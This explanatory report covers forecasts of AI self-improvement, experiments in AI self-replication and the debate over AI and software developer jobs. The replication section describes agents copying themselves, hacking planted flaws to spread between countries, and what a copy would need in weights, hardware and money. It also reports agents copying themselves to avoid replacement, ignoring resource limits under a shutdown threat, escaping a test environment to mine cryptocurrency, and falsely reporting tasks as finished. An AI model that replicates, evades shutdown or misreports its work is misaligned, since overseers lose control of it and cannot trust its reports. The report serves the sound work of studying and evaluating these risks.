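According to SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that tracks such predictions, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but this doesn't refute his argument, which depends on what happens after such a machine exists.

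In 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% or higher chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028. He didn't expect this to happen in 2026, but thought that a small model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two. One reason was that AI can complete increasingly long tasks. METR found that in 2022, AI could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 30 seconds. By 2026, that had risen to tasks that take about 12 hours.

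That trend is impressive, but compute also grew enormously over the same period, so it isn't evidence that AI was driving its own progress. Clark's forecast is about people becoming unnecessary, which could happen without AI improving faster and faster. Clark expects that AI systems without original ideas could still advance themselves, but more slowly.

Davidson and Houlden gave a probability of about 60% that, once AI can do all AI research, better software alone would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year. They put the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20%. These figures depend heavily on their guess at r.

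In June 2026, Anthropic considered it most likely that AI would keep speeding up the work of building AI while people directed it. *RSI Is the New AGI* summarises this as one of Anthropic's three scenarios. In the other two, AI either stays less capable than the best engineers or becomes able to improve itself.

The article also quotes several sceptics. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, pointed to "data and compute bottlenecks". Arun Rao, who teaches at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought the process would take longer than Anthropic expected. Neither gave a date or a probability in the article, so their forecasts are harder to check than Clark's.

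Anthropic's financial interest is another reason for caution. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that METR's report on Anthropic appeared shortly before the company planned to go public, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors would pay more for a company whose product might soon improve itself. But the forecast could still be right, and Clark describes reaching it reluctantly.

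In August, the researcher Zitong Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that genuine self-improvement had not arrived, because people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve and AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. A month later, AIDE² partly overcame the first limitation by choosing its own changes, though only within code that people had picked out for it. The second limitation remained, because changes were kept or rejected based on scores from tests that people had set up.

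## Can an AI system copy itself without help?

AI systems have made working copies of themselves in several experiments, usually because somebody told them to and always on machines that researchers had set up for the purpose. Nobody has yet shown an AI system that copies itself across the real internet and keeps the copies running.

Software can already copy itself, as computer worms do. The hard part for a modern AI system is setting up everything the copy needs to run.

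### A description used twice

In the late 1940s, von Neumann devised a scheme for a self-copying machine that avoids an infinite regress. A machine that builds a copy of itself seems to need a complete plan of itself. But the plan is part of the machine, so it would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on.

His machine has four parts:

1. A constructor reads a description and builds whatever it describes.
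2. A copier duplicates a description without interpreting it.
3. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and attaches the new description to the new machine.
4. A description covers the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not itself.

The machine uses the description twice. The constructor follows it as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then treats the description as plain data and duplicates it. The new machine has everything the old one had, so it can copy itself too. Living cells similarly read their DNA to make proteins and separately copy it when they divide.

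The same idea fits into one line of the programming language Python:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The text in quotes is the description, stored as `s`. It contains a gap, marked `%r`, and a `%%`, which stands for a single percent sign. The command `print(s%s)` uses `s` as a template and fills the gap with `s` itself, quotation marks included, so the program prints exactly the line above. `s` supplies the outer parts of that line as instructions and the quoted text in the middle as data.

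Programmers call this a quine. It only produces text, which somebody has to save and run on a computer that already has Python.

### Copying programs that nobody wrote

People write quines, programs that print their own code, on purpose. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes Tierra, an earlier project in which Thomas Ray wrote a self-copying program by hand and let its copies compete for memory and processor time. Some mutated copies became parasites on the others. Tierra couldn't show how a first self-copying program might arise, because Ray had written the first one himself.

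In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without a self-replicating program. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random characters each. Only ten of the 256 possible characters are instructions, and most of the others do nothing.

In each round, or epoch, the software pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result and splits it back into two. The instructions can copy or alter characters anywhere in the joined pair, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner. Nothing scores the programs or rewards them for copying.

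Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. The researchers detected takeovers mainly by compressing the whole soup, because repeated text compresses better than random text.

One of these programs consists of eight instructions followed by their mirror image. It copies itself backwards, one character at a time, and the reversed copy is identical because the program reads the same in both directions. It needs no separate description of itself because the same characters act as instructions when the program runs and as data when it copies them.

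Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then changed the conditions to find out where the copying programs came from.

| Conditions | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|
| Random start, 16,000 epochs | 40% |
| The same, without random mutations and with a fixed order of pairings | About 50% |
| Random start, 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| One hand-written copying program added, 128 epochs | 22% |

The low figure for short runs suggests that copying programs were rarely present at the start. The hand-written program sometimes took over within 128 epochs, though it usually failed. Random mutations weren't necessary either. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copying programs arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

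Two years later, a team that included two of the same researchers partly revised this conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a new detector that tests programs one at a time, which let them separate the first appearance of a copying program from its takeover of the soup. The first copying program appeared in the soup after about 5 million tested programs on average. Picking characters completely at random took 29 million, which fits the earlier conclusion. But when the researchers made half of the characters instructions, random picking took only 450,000. Adding one more useful character to the favoured half cut this to 94,000.

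So a copying program can appear without programs interacting, and interaction isn't an especially good way of finding one. But the copying program can't spread without interaction, because it spreads by overwriting other programs.

Whether copying programs appear on their own also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest copying program they could write took 60 characters. A variant of SUBLEQ allowed one of 25 characters. No copying program appeared in either language after billions of executions, although hand-written ones spread quickly once the researchers added them.

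A copying program can therefore arise by chance only if it is very short. A language model's weights take up billions of characters, so nothing like a language model will appear in a soup. The experiment does show that software can copy itself without anything resembling a wish to survive.

### What a copy of an AI system needs

A file of weights works like von Neumann's description. A computer can copy it as plain data, without anyone understanding what is in it, and another computer can then load it and run it. Any operating system has a command for copying files, so duplicating the weights is the least of the difficulties. A working copy of an AI agent needs four things:

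| What the copy needs | What this involves |
|---|---|
| Weights | A file of tens or hundreds of gigabytes for the models in these tests |
| Software | A program that runs the model, and agent code that lets it issue commands and keep track of what it has done |
| A machine | Usually one with powerful graphics processors |
| Money or access | Rent for the machine, or control over somebody else's |

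A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. This fits on a single high-end graphics processor, but not on the one in an ordinary office laptop.

Whether the model is open or closed also matters a lot. Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Alibaba's Qwen, and an agent built on it may have them on the same machine. The weights of Claude or GPT stay on the company's servers, and an agent built on either sends requests there. If such an agent copies its software to a second computer, both copies still depend on those servers, and the company can stop both by cutting off access.

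Von Neumann also wanted his machine to build its own hardware, whereas an AI system that copies itself has to find hardware that people have already built. Whether machines can build physical machines is a separate question.

### Telling a model to replicate

The 2023 report *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* defined a wider skill, "autonomous replication and adaptation", as an AI system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new problems in the real world.

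In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two open models could copy themselves. For *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) gave each model agent software and told it to replicate itself as a running instance on the same device. A trial succeeded if it ended with a separate copy running, with its own model and agent program. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in five of ten, and neither model refused in any trial.

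In some failed trials, Llama didn't recognise that a copy needs a running model, and in at least one it started a dummy server instead. Another agent suspected a conflict between programs and shut down the model it was running on, which ended the trial.

Three months later the team published a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They tested 32 open models, with ten trials each. This time an agent had to move its files to a separate container, an isolated environment that behaves like another computer. The researchers supplied the login details but left some necessary software off the installation list, so the agent had to notice what was missing. Small models had 40 minutes and large ones had two hours.

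Eleven of the 32 systems made at least one working copy. The success rate reached 70% for two models, one with 123 billion weights and one with only 32 billion. Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded 30% of the time. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to copy themselves more often, and none of the lowest scorers succeeded.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently tested stronger models and reported that they failed at key steps. Pan and colleagues thought the companies' agent software had held the models back. That may be part of the reason, but the tests also differed. The companies' tests included tasks such as setting up a bitcoin wallet or renting a machine from a cloud provider, whereas the agents in Shanghai received a login to an available machine. On the other hand, Pan and colleagues required agents to make a full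 copy of themselves, while the companies only required them to install a different, smaller model.

The Shanghai experiments leave little doubt that a fairly ordinary open model can install and start a copy of itself when a person asks it to and provides the hardware. A competent system administrator could do the same task in an afternoon. The experiments provide little evidence about whether a model could copy itself without help.

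### Finding a machine and paying for it

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tests the other abilities an agent would need to copy itself. It has 20 task families in four groups: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping control of those machines. Where possible, the institute replaced outside services, such as payment companies, with simulations.

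The best of seven leading models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions counted. These are scores for ten attempts at a task, where a single success is enough. A model that succeeded on just 7% of its attempts would pass this mark, because the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

An agent working in secret might not get ten attempts, and it would have to complete many tasks in a row.

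The models were good at using cloud providers' websites and sending cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the identity check, which asked for a selfie and a matching identity card. They also had trouble extracting model weights from systems with realistic security and setting up copies that would keep running.

The identity check matters because a copy has to pay for the machine it runs on. If a suitable machine rents for $2 an hour, the copy has to bring in about $1,460 a month, and receiving and spending that much normally requires a bank. The institute expected models to improve quickly at this test because better image generators had come out since its evaluation.

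RepliBench may also have underestimated some models' abilities. A few identified the test as a simulation and then refused to continue, and others reported a task as finished without doing any of it.

Scores have risen quickly. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute tracks 11 of the 20 families over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. Models were still weakest at the later stages, which involve setting up copies and keeping access to them. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

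### From one computer to the next

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an American security laboratory, published an experiment in which an agent had to break into a computer over a network, move a model and its agent software there, and start a working copy. The researchers planted security flaws in the target machines. They told the agents to replicate and identified the machines to attack, but did not tell them what the flaws were.

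| Agent | What it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's weights | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's weights | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own weights | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own weights | 6% to 19% |

A year earlier, the best rate had been about 6%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

In the test behind the widely reported 81%, Claude installed Qwen because it can't reach its own weights, so the figure isn't strictly a rate of self-replication. The result shows that Claude clearly has the skills to copy a model onto a weakly defended machine, but it doesn't measure how well a copy of Claude would carry on.

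This makes a big difference over several steps. Suppose each step gets one try. If Claude could copy itself, it would complete three steps in a row about 53% of the time (0.81³). If Claude takes the first step and Qwen takes the next two, at the smaller Qwen's rate of 33%, all three steps succeed about 9% of the time (0.81 × 0.33²).

Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, reports that Qwen3.6-27B completed such a chain from a single prompt, spreading across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it after three stages, while the last copy was still working. Shutting down a real chain like this could require the four countries to cooperate.

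Palisade also built a simulator in which Claude produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. It assumes an unlimited supply of machines as easy to break into as the ones in the test. The researchers call this figure an upper limit, since a real agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough processors. They also think good defences would stop most attempts.

The outside experts interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were not very alarmed. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called the system "a worm with a planner attached". Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence saw it as a series of fairly standard intrusion steps. Both points are fair, but these agents worked out a new attack for each machine instead of following one written in advance, as a worm does.

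A more practical objection is that the files are very large. One of the weight files in the experiment was about 119 gigabytes, and moving that much data through a company's network should attract attention if anyone is monitoring it. At one gigabit per second, though, the transfer would take only about 16 minutes.

Watkins also thought that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly copy itself, because it needs too much hardware. Hardware requirements restrict small models less. Qwen3.6-27B ran on one graphics processor and did better than the older Qwen model that has more than four times as many weights. If small models keep improving, file size and hardware will become less of an obstacle.

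The planted flaws are the most serious limitation, because nobody knows how much lower the rates would be against ordinary machines, though they wouldn't be zero. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns a multi-day hack of a real company, Hugging Face, by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

### An evidence review that stops too early

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative". The review searched only for studies up to August 2025, and the models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier. It therefore doesn't cover Palisade's result from five months before the review, and isn't a rebuttal of it.

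The reviewers assessed just two studies of replication, the larger Shanghai study and RepliBench. Three of them judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it and would apply outside the laboratory. The Shanghai study was rated as weak evidence that models can replicate, and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. Under the review's rules, such a tie counts as speculative.

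The two studies are compatible, because a model may be able to install itself on a machine that someone gives it but unable to obtain one on its own. Uuk and colleagues recognise that the studies are complementary, but their scoring system treats replication as a single item, so the results cancel out.

Palisade's experiment would probably move the rating to "weakly plausible", the label that most of the other properties in the review received. The rating would be unlikely to go higher, because the experiment's targets were artificial too. The only fully realistic test of whether an AI system can spread across the internet is to let it try. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers may never be able to collect strong evidence on the most dangerous abilities responsibly.

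They also stress that their labels describe the quality of the evidence and are not probabilities. "Speculative" doesn't mean unlikely.

### Would the copies last?

None of these experiments tested whether a population of copies could survive while people tried to remove it. On average, each copy has to make at least one more before somebody shuts it down, or the population will die out.

Suppose a copy attacks one machine an hour and succeeds about a third of the time, as Qwen did in Palisade's test. It then has to last three hours on average to replace itself. If real machines are harder to enter and only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, it has to last a hundred hours, or about four days. Whether the copies spread or disappear depends on the success rate against real targets and on how quickly defenders react, and nobody has measured either for an AI system that copies itself.

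Even without defenders, new copying programs often fail. When a single hand-written copying program was placed in the soup of random programs, it took over only 22% of the time, because other programs could overwrite it before it spread.

Defenders also have advantages that don't appear in these tests. A copy of a large model uses a lot of electricity and processor time, so the owner of a hijacked machine may notice that it runs slowly or costs more to run. A copy on a rented machine will stop if nobody pays the bill. But a copy could lie dormant as a file, which costs almost nothing to store. People still find old worms on neglected computers years after their release.

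Palisade expects both attackers and defenders to rely on AI agents eventually. Agents that can find a flaw can also help fix it, and the advantage will go to whichever side finds it first.

### Being able to and being inclined to

In the experiments so far, researchers usually told the agent to replicate. Success under this instruction shows that an agent can replicate, but not that it would do so unasked. The AI Security Institute notes that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not show that a model would try to replicate spontaneously.

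In one of their later trials, Pan and colleagues tested whether an agent would copy itself without being told to. The agent read a file saying that a new version would replace it and that the old one would be shut down permanently because of its self-replication risk, so it had just read about the idea of copying itself. Its instructions were to keep the system running and preserve ongoing processes during the upgrade. The agent copied itself to another server. Since making a copy is one way to keep the system running, the trial is a better example of an ambiguous instruction than of a survival instinct.

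Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, studied this more systematically with 21 models. Each agent ran as an online service on a cluster, a group of computers managed together. In one scenario, demand rose and the agent had to restore normal service. In the other, an outside process kept shrinking the service and the agent had to keep it available. The instructions never mentioned replication, but adding copies of the service was an effective response. The researchers ran ten trials of each scenario and counted how often an agent made more copies than the task needed.

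| Model | Made too many copies when demand rose | Made too many copies when the service shrank |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

When demand rose, both models successfully made copies in every trial, so a test of ability alone couldn't have distinguished them. But Claude averaged two new copies per trial, while Qwen averaged 6.6. The order was reversed in the other scenario, so it makes little sense to call either model prone to replicate without specifying the situation.

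These copies were far from an escape. The agents were adding instances of a service on a cluster they had permission to manage, which is a routine job for an engineer. The weights of the closed models never left their companies' servers. Making a few spare copies may also simply be cautious when something keeps removing parts of a service that must stay available.

Zhang and colleagues also tried forbidding the agents to use any of the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then made copies in two trials out of ten, down from nine. When the researchers also warned that failed agents would be shut down and replaced, the number rose to three. They interpret this as a tendency to ignore constraints when self-preservation is at stake, but one extra trial is very weak evidence for that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies in both conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial,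 though never more than the task needed.

The evidence that models are inclined to replicate is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they can. Still, there are some warning signs. In December 2025, according to Live Science, researchers linked to Alibaba described an experimental agent that got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Nobody had asked it to acquire money, which a self-copying system would need.

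A model's lack of inclination to copy itself would also be limited comfort, because people can instruct it to. Watkins considers criminals with AI agents a more realistic near-term danger than a model that spreads by itself. The AI Security Institute finds that users can cheaply remove the refusals trained into an open model, and the two models in the first Shanghai study had no such refusals.

### Replication in company safety policies

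AI companies used to give self-replication a prominent place in their policies for deciding when a model has become dangerous. According to Pan and colleagues, OpenAI's framework treated "self-replication with minimal human instruction" as a critical risk, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic had similar categories.

The companies have since given more weight to the ability to automate AI research. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with one for AI research and development and kept general autonomy as a checkpoint that triggers further testing. In April 2025, OpenAI moved replication to its "research categories", risks it studies without setting a formal threshold.

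There is a good argument for this change. A copy is no more capable than the original, and a mediocre agent on a thousand machines may be mostly a nuisance. A model that can do AI research could lead to much more capable systems, and could probably also copy itself.

The argument against it is that replication makes every other problem harder to contain. METR argued in 2024 that the harm a misaligned agent can do is limited as long as people can catch it and shut it down, and that the ability to replicate raises this limit. Some small open models can also replicate already, though they are nowhere near automating AI research, so a threshold based on research ability would not catch them.

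Several researchers have proposed rules about what AI systems do rather than what they can do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell would forbid any attempt at self-replication, successful or not, partly because attempts are relatively easy to define and detect. A consensus statement by Yoshua Bengio and others would forbid AI systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance.

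A rule of this kind would cover a weak model that tries to copy itself and fails, which a capability threshold would miss. But the rule has to specify what counts as approval. The operators who put Zhang and colleagues' agents in charge of a cluster allowed them to add copies of a service without saying how many.

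## Are machines replacing the people who write software?

AI now does much of the coding, but the United States still has more software developers than before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Their number is growing more slowly than it used to, and young people looking for a first job have done much worse than experienced developers. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

If AI is going to shrink an occupation, the effect should appear early among programmers, because they use AI so heavily. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) reports that in early 2025, computer and mathematical jobs made up 3.4% of the US workforce but accounted for more than a third of requests to Claude.

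AI clearly does many programming tasks. Claude writes over 80% of new code at Anthropic, although most companies are well behind that. It is harder to tell how this has affected output, jobs and pay. AI can do a task without saving time, since checking the result may take as long as doing the work, and saving time doesn't necessarily eliminate jobs.

### Do programmers work faster with AI?

In the first controlled trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a small web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types, finished in less than half the time taken by those without it. But a short task that starts from nothing is about the easiest case for AI, and most programmers spend their days changing large existing programs.

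Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR tested something closer to ordinary work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

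The trial's finding of a slowdown is out of date because the tools have improved a lot. But the trial is still a good reason to distrust programmers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

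METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI reduces the total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. If the developer leaves the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

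Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say by how much. It is redesigning the study.

National figures give a rough check. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, divided the country's inflation-adjusted software output by its number of developers. Output per developer grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, leaving it about 6% above the old trend by 2025. Bessen also cites case studies with gains of 30% to 50% or more. If those are right, either few developers had made such gains by 2025 or much of the time saved didn't turn into finished software.

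### How cheaper code can create jobs

Suppose 100 developers each write one program a year. Each program sells for $200,000, all of which goes to the developer's pay. AI then lets each developer write two programs a year, so the price falls to $100,000. The number of developers needed now depends on how many more programs customers buy at the lower price.

| | Before AI | Elastic demand | Inelastic demand |
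|---|---|---|---|
| Programs per developer | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Price of a program | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Programs sold | 100 | 300 | 140 |
| Total spending | $20 million | $30 million | $14 million |
| Developers needed | 100 | 150 | 70 |

Economists call demand elastic when a price cut raises sales enough to increase total spending. In this example, jobs increase too. When demand is inelastic, customers buy a bit more but spend less overall, and developers lose work.

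Demand for software has been elastic for decades. Bessen finds that output per developer rose 150% between 2003 and 2025, thanks to better tools, cloud computing and free shared code. Total output rose even faster, so companies hired more developers. Bessen argues that a further 50% gain from AI should have the same effect.

This may be too confident, because the 150% took 22 years. If the next 50% comes in two or three years, customers may not think of new uses for software fast enough. Crane and Soto also expect the extra demand to show up more in the long run, once businesses have developed new products.

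Bessen himself gives an example of demand running out. During the nineteenth century, machines took over most of the work of making cloth, but people bought so much more of the cheaper cloth that textile employment kept growing. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had plenty of clothes, so lower prices no longer increased sales much and textile jobs disappeared.

AI could also break the link in a way that looms did not. Suppose each developer can now oversee four programs a year, but half of each program's $100,000 price pays for AI. Customers still buy 300 programs and spend $30 million. Developers receive $15 million of that, enough to employ 75 of them. Demand is as elastic as before, but a quarter of the original jobs have disappeared.

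### The total is still rising

According to Bessen, the United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. Lemire (2026) reports in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that developers made up a larger share of the population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly, to about $148,000.

Crane and Soto, of the Federal Reserve Board, report less reassuring findings. They looked at a wider group of "coders", who make up about 3.7% of all US workers. The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and by only about 1% a year afterwards. Their group includes "computer programmers", a job title that has been in decline for decades, which may partly explain why their figures look worse than Bessen's.

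Crane and Soto checked whether the slowdown in coding jobs was due to weakness in the industries that employ coders. They calculated how many coders there would have been if each industry had kept the same proportion of them. An industry with 400 coders that grows by 5%, for example, should have 420. If it has only 405, the industry's growth doesn't explain the shortfall. After this correction, growth in the number of coders was still about 3 percentage points a year lower than before ChatGPT.

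The method rules out a general slump in the industries that employ coders, but not other changes that affect coders more than their colleagues, such as a tax on writing software or a decision to move programming abroad.

### The canaries

The best-known evidence of harm is about young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and put software development and customer service near the top. They have updated the paper several times, and the August 2026 version covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026.

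Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number working in other occupations grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the others. A year earlier the gap was 15%, and older workers had no comparable gap.

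Employment of young people fell mostly because companies hired fewer of them, not because they fired them. Base pay hardly changed, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which are an important part of pay in software. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people tend to have AI do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help them do the tasks themselves.

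Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI has caused widespread job losses. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of their sample, and total employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%. The Budget Lab at Yale's tracking also found no widespread decline in exposed jobs. A Brookings review of the research describes another study in which unemployment rose less in the more exposed occupations. Researchers disagree mainly about what is happening to young workers and whether AI is the cause.

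### What else could explain it?

In March 2022 the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, which made it more expensive for software companies to fund new projects. The companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and may have been correcting for it. A tax change that year also stopped them from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it. Remote work had made it easier to use programmers in other countries, and harder to train beginners.

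Timing supports some of these explanations. Pallás (2026), in *Good Night, and Good Luck*, points out that software job postings peaked before ChatGPT existed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested each explanation by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. Before any adjustment, young people's employment had grown by 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed group.

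| Explanation | How they tested it | Gap afterwards | Weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to rate changes | 17.8 points | The sensitivities come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods |
| Over-hiring and the tax change | Left out computer occupations, then technology firms | About the same, or slightly smaller | It removes most of the developers |
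| Remote work and outsourcing | Adjusted for how often job postings offer remote work | 15.2 points | Another team got a different answer from other data |
| Education | Adjusted for the share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points | AI may itself be what is hurting graduates |

The second test leaves out computer jobs, so it helps least with the question about programmers. If the pattern survives without those jobs, over-hiring in technology can't be the main reason young people in customer service are struggling, but it could still be a large part of the reason young developers are. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) attributes the steep fall among young developers to "various factors". It also found that, after allowing for changes affecting each firm as a whole, the decline in exposed jobs became noticeable only in 2024, so the earlier part probably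 had other causes.

The strongest argument against a simple correction is that the decline hasn't stopped. Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, but by November 2022 the gap was roughly back to its 2018 and 2019 level. It then kept growing for more than three years, including while interest rates were falling.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, it was only 2.2 points in a large government survey but 13.2 in the ADP records. The two sources agree much better on professional, information and financial services, where the gaps are 21.3 and 23.1 points. Many developers work in these industries, so the ADP figures may be a better guide to software than to the whole economy.

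### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

If AI is responsible, firms that use it should have cut back more than firms that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers to official records of pay and hours. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development. They compared changes in earnings between people who used chatbots and similar people who didn't.

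Two years after ChatGPT's release, there was no difference in earnings or hours, and the data ruled out an average effect of more than 2%. This was true even for people who used chatbots every day or reported big gains in productivity.

The same decline in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI appeared in Denmark, but firms that encouraged chatbot use did not cut back more than other firms. This is the best evidence that something other than AI caused the decline, and the comparison is more direct than any in the American payroll data.

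But the Danish records end in December 2024, when most people used AI to answer questions and draft text. Agents that could finish a programming task were still rare. The comparison would also miss any firm that had not yet adopted AI but had stopped hiring beginners because it expected AI to replace them soon.

The American data allow only a weaker version of this test. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell most, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most relative to their population. Those states may also be where technology companies had over-hired.

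### Hiring in autumn 2026

Beginners and experienced developers now face different job markets. *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that postings for beginner developers fell by 27% in four years, while pay for senior developers jumped. That period began near the peak of the hiring boom, which makes the fall look worse. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that US software listings have risen by 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment of young developers has fallen by 20%.

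Job postings are an imperfect measure, since a company can advertise a job without filling it. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, tracked openings at more than 9,000 technology companies and concluded in November that demand for engineers had stalled. Demand for product managers, who decide what a team should build, was still strong.

Two studies of graduates seem to contradict each other. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment had fallen by 5 percentage points and earnings by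 13%.

Both can be right, because Fairlie and Wu's main result covers graduates in every subject, so trouble in a few of them might not show. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop also doesn't count as unemployed. The Census Bureau paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying industries. This would also explain why the payroll records show little change in pay, because they show what people in exposed jobs earn but not what happens to people who trained for those jobs and ended up elsewhere.

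### What programmers do now

Developers increasingly spend their time deciding what a program should do, assigning the work to agents, and checking the results. Some of METR's participants had changed which tasks they took on to suit agents' strengths. In Denmark, about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks because of them, such as reviewing AI output or fitting AI into a team's work.

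This shift helps explain why software output hasn't risen as fast as coding speed. Amdahl's point about the slow parts of a job applies here too. If an agent takes over all 12 hours of coding in a developer's 40-hour week, the developer is only about 1.4 times as productive, and an extra 6 hours of reviewing the agent's code cuts that to about 1.2 times. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* identifies requirements, review and testing as the steps that still slow teams down. It also cites research by DORA, a group that studies software teams, linking AI to more frequent releases but less stable software.

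In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) treat coding agents as a normal technology that changes the profession without abolishing it. Bessen is more cautious about the long run. He thinks people are still needed to design products and verify that the software works as designed, but accepts that jobs could fall if software no longer needed any human labour.

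The new work suits experienced people better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at replacing textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has, but worse at replacing what people learn on the job, such as which shortcut will cause trouble a year later. Their evidence is only suggestive, since the link between textbook knowledge and falling employment is no longer significant once they adjust for education.

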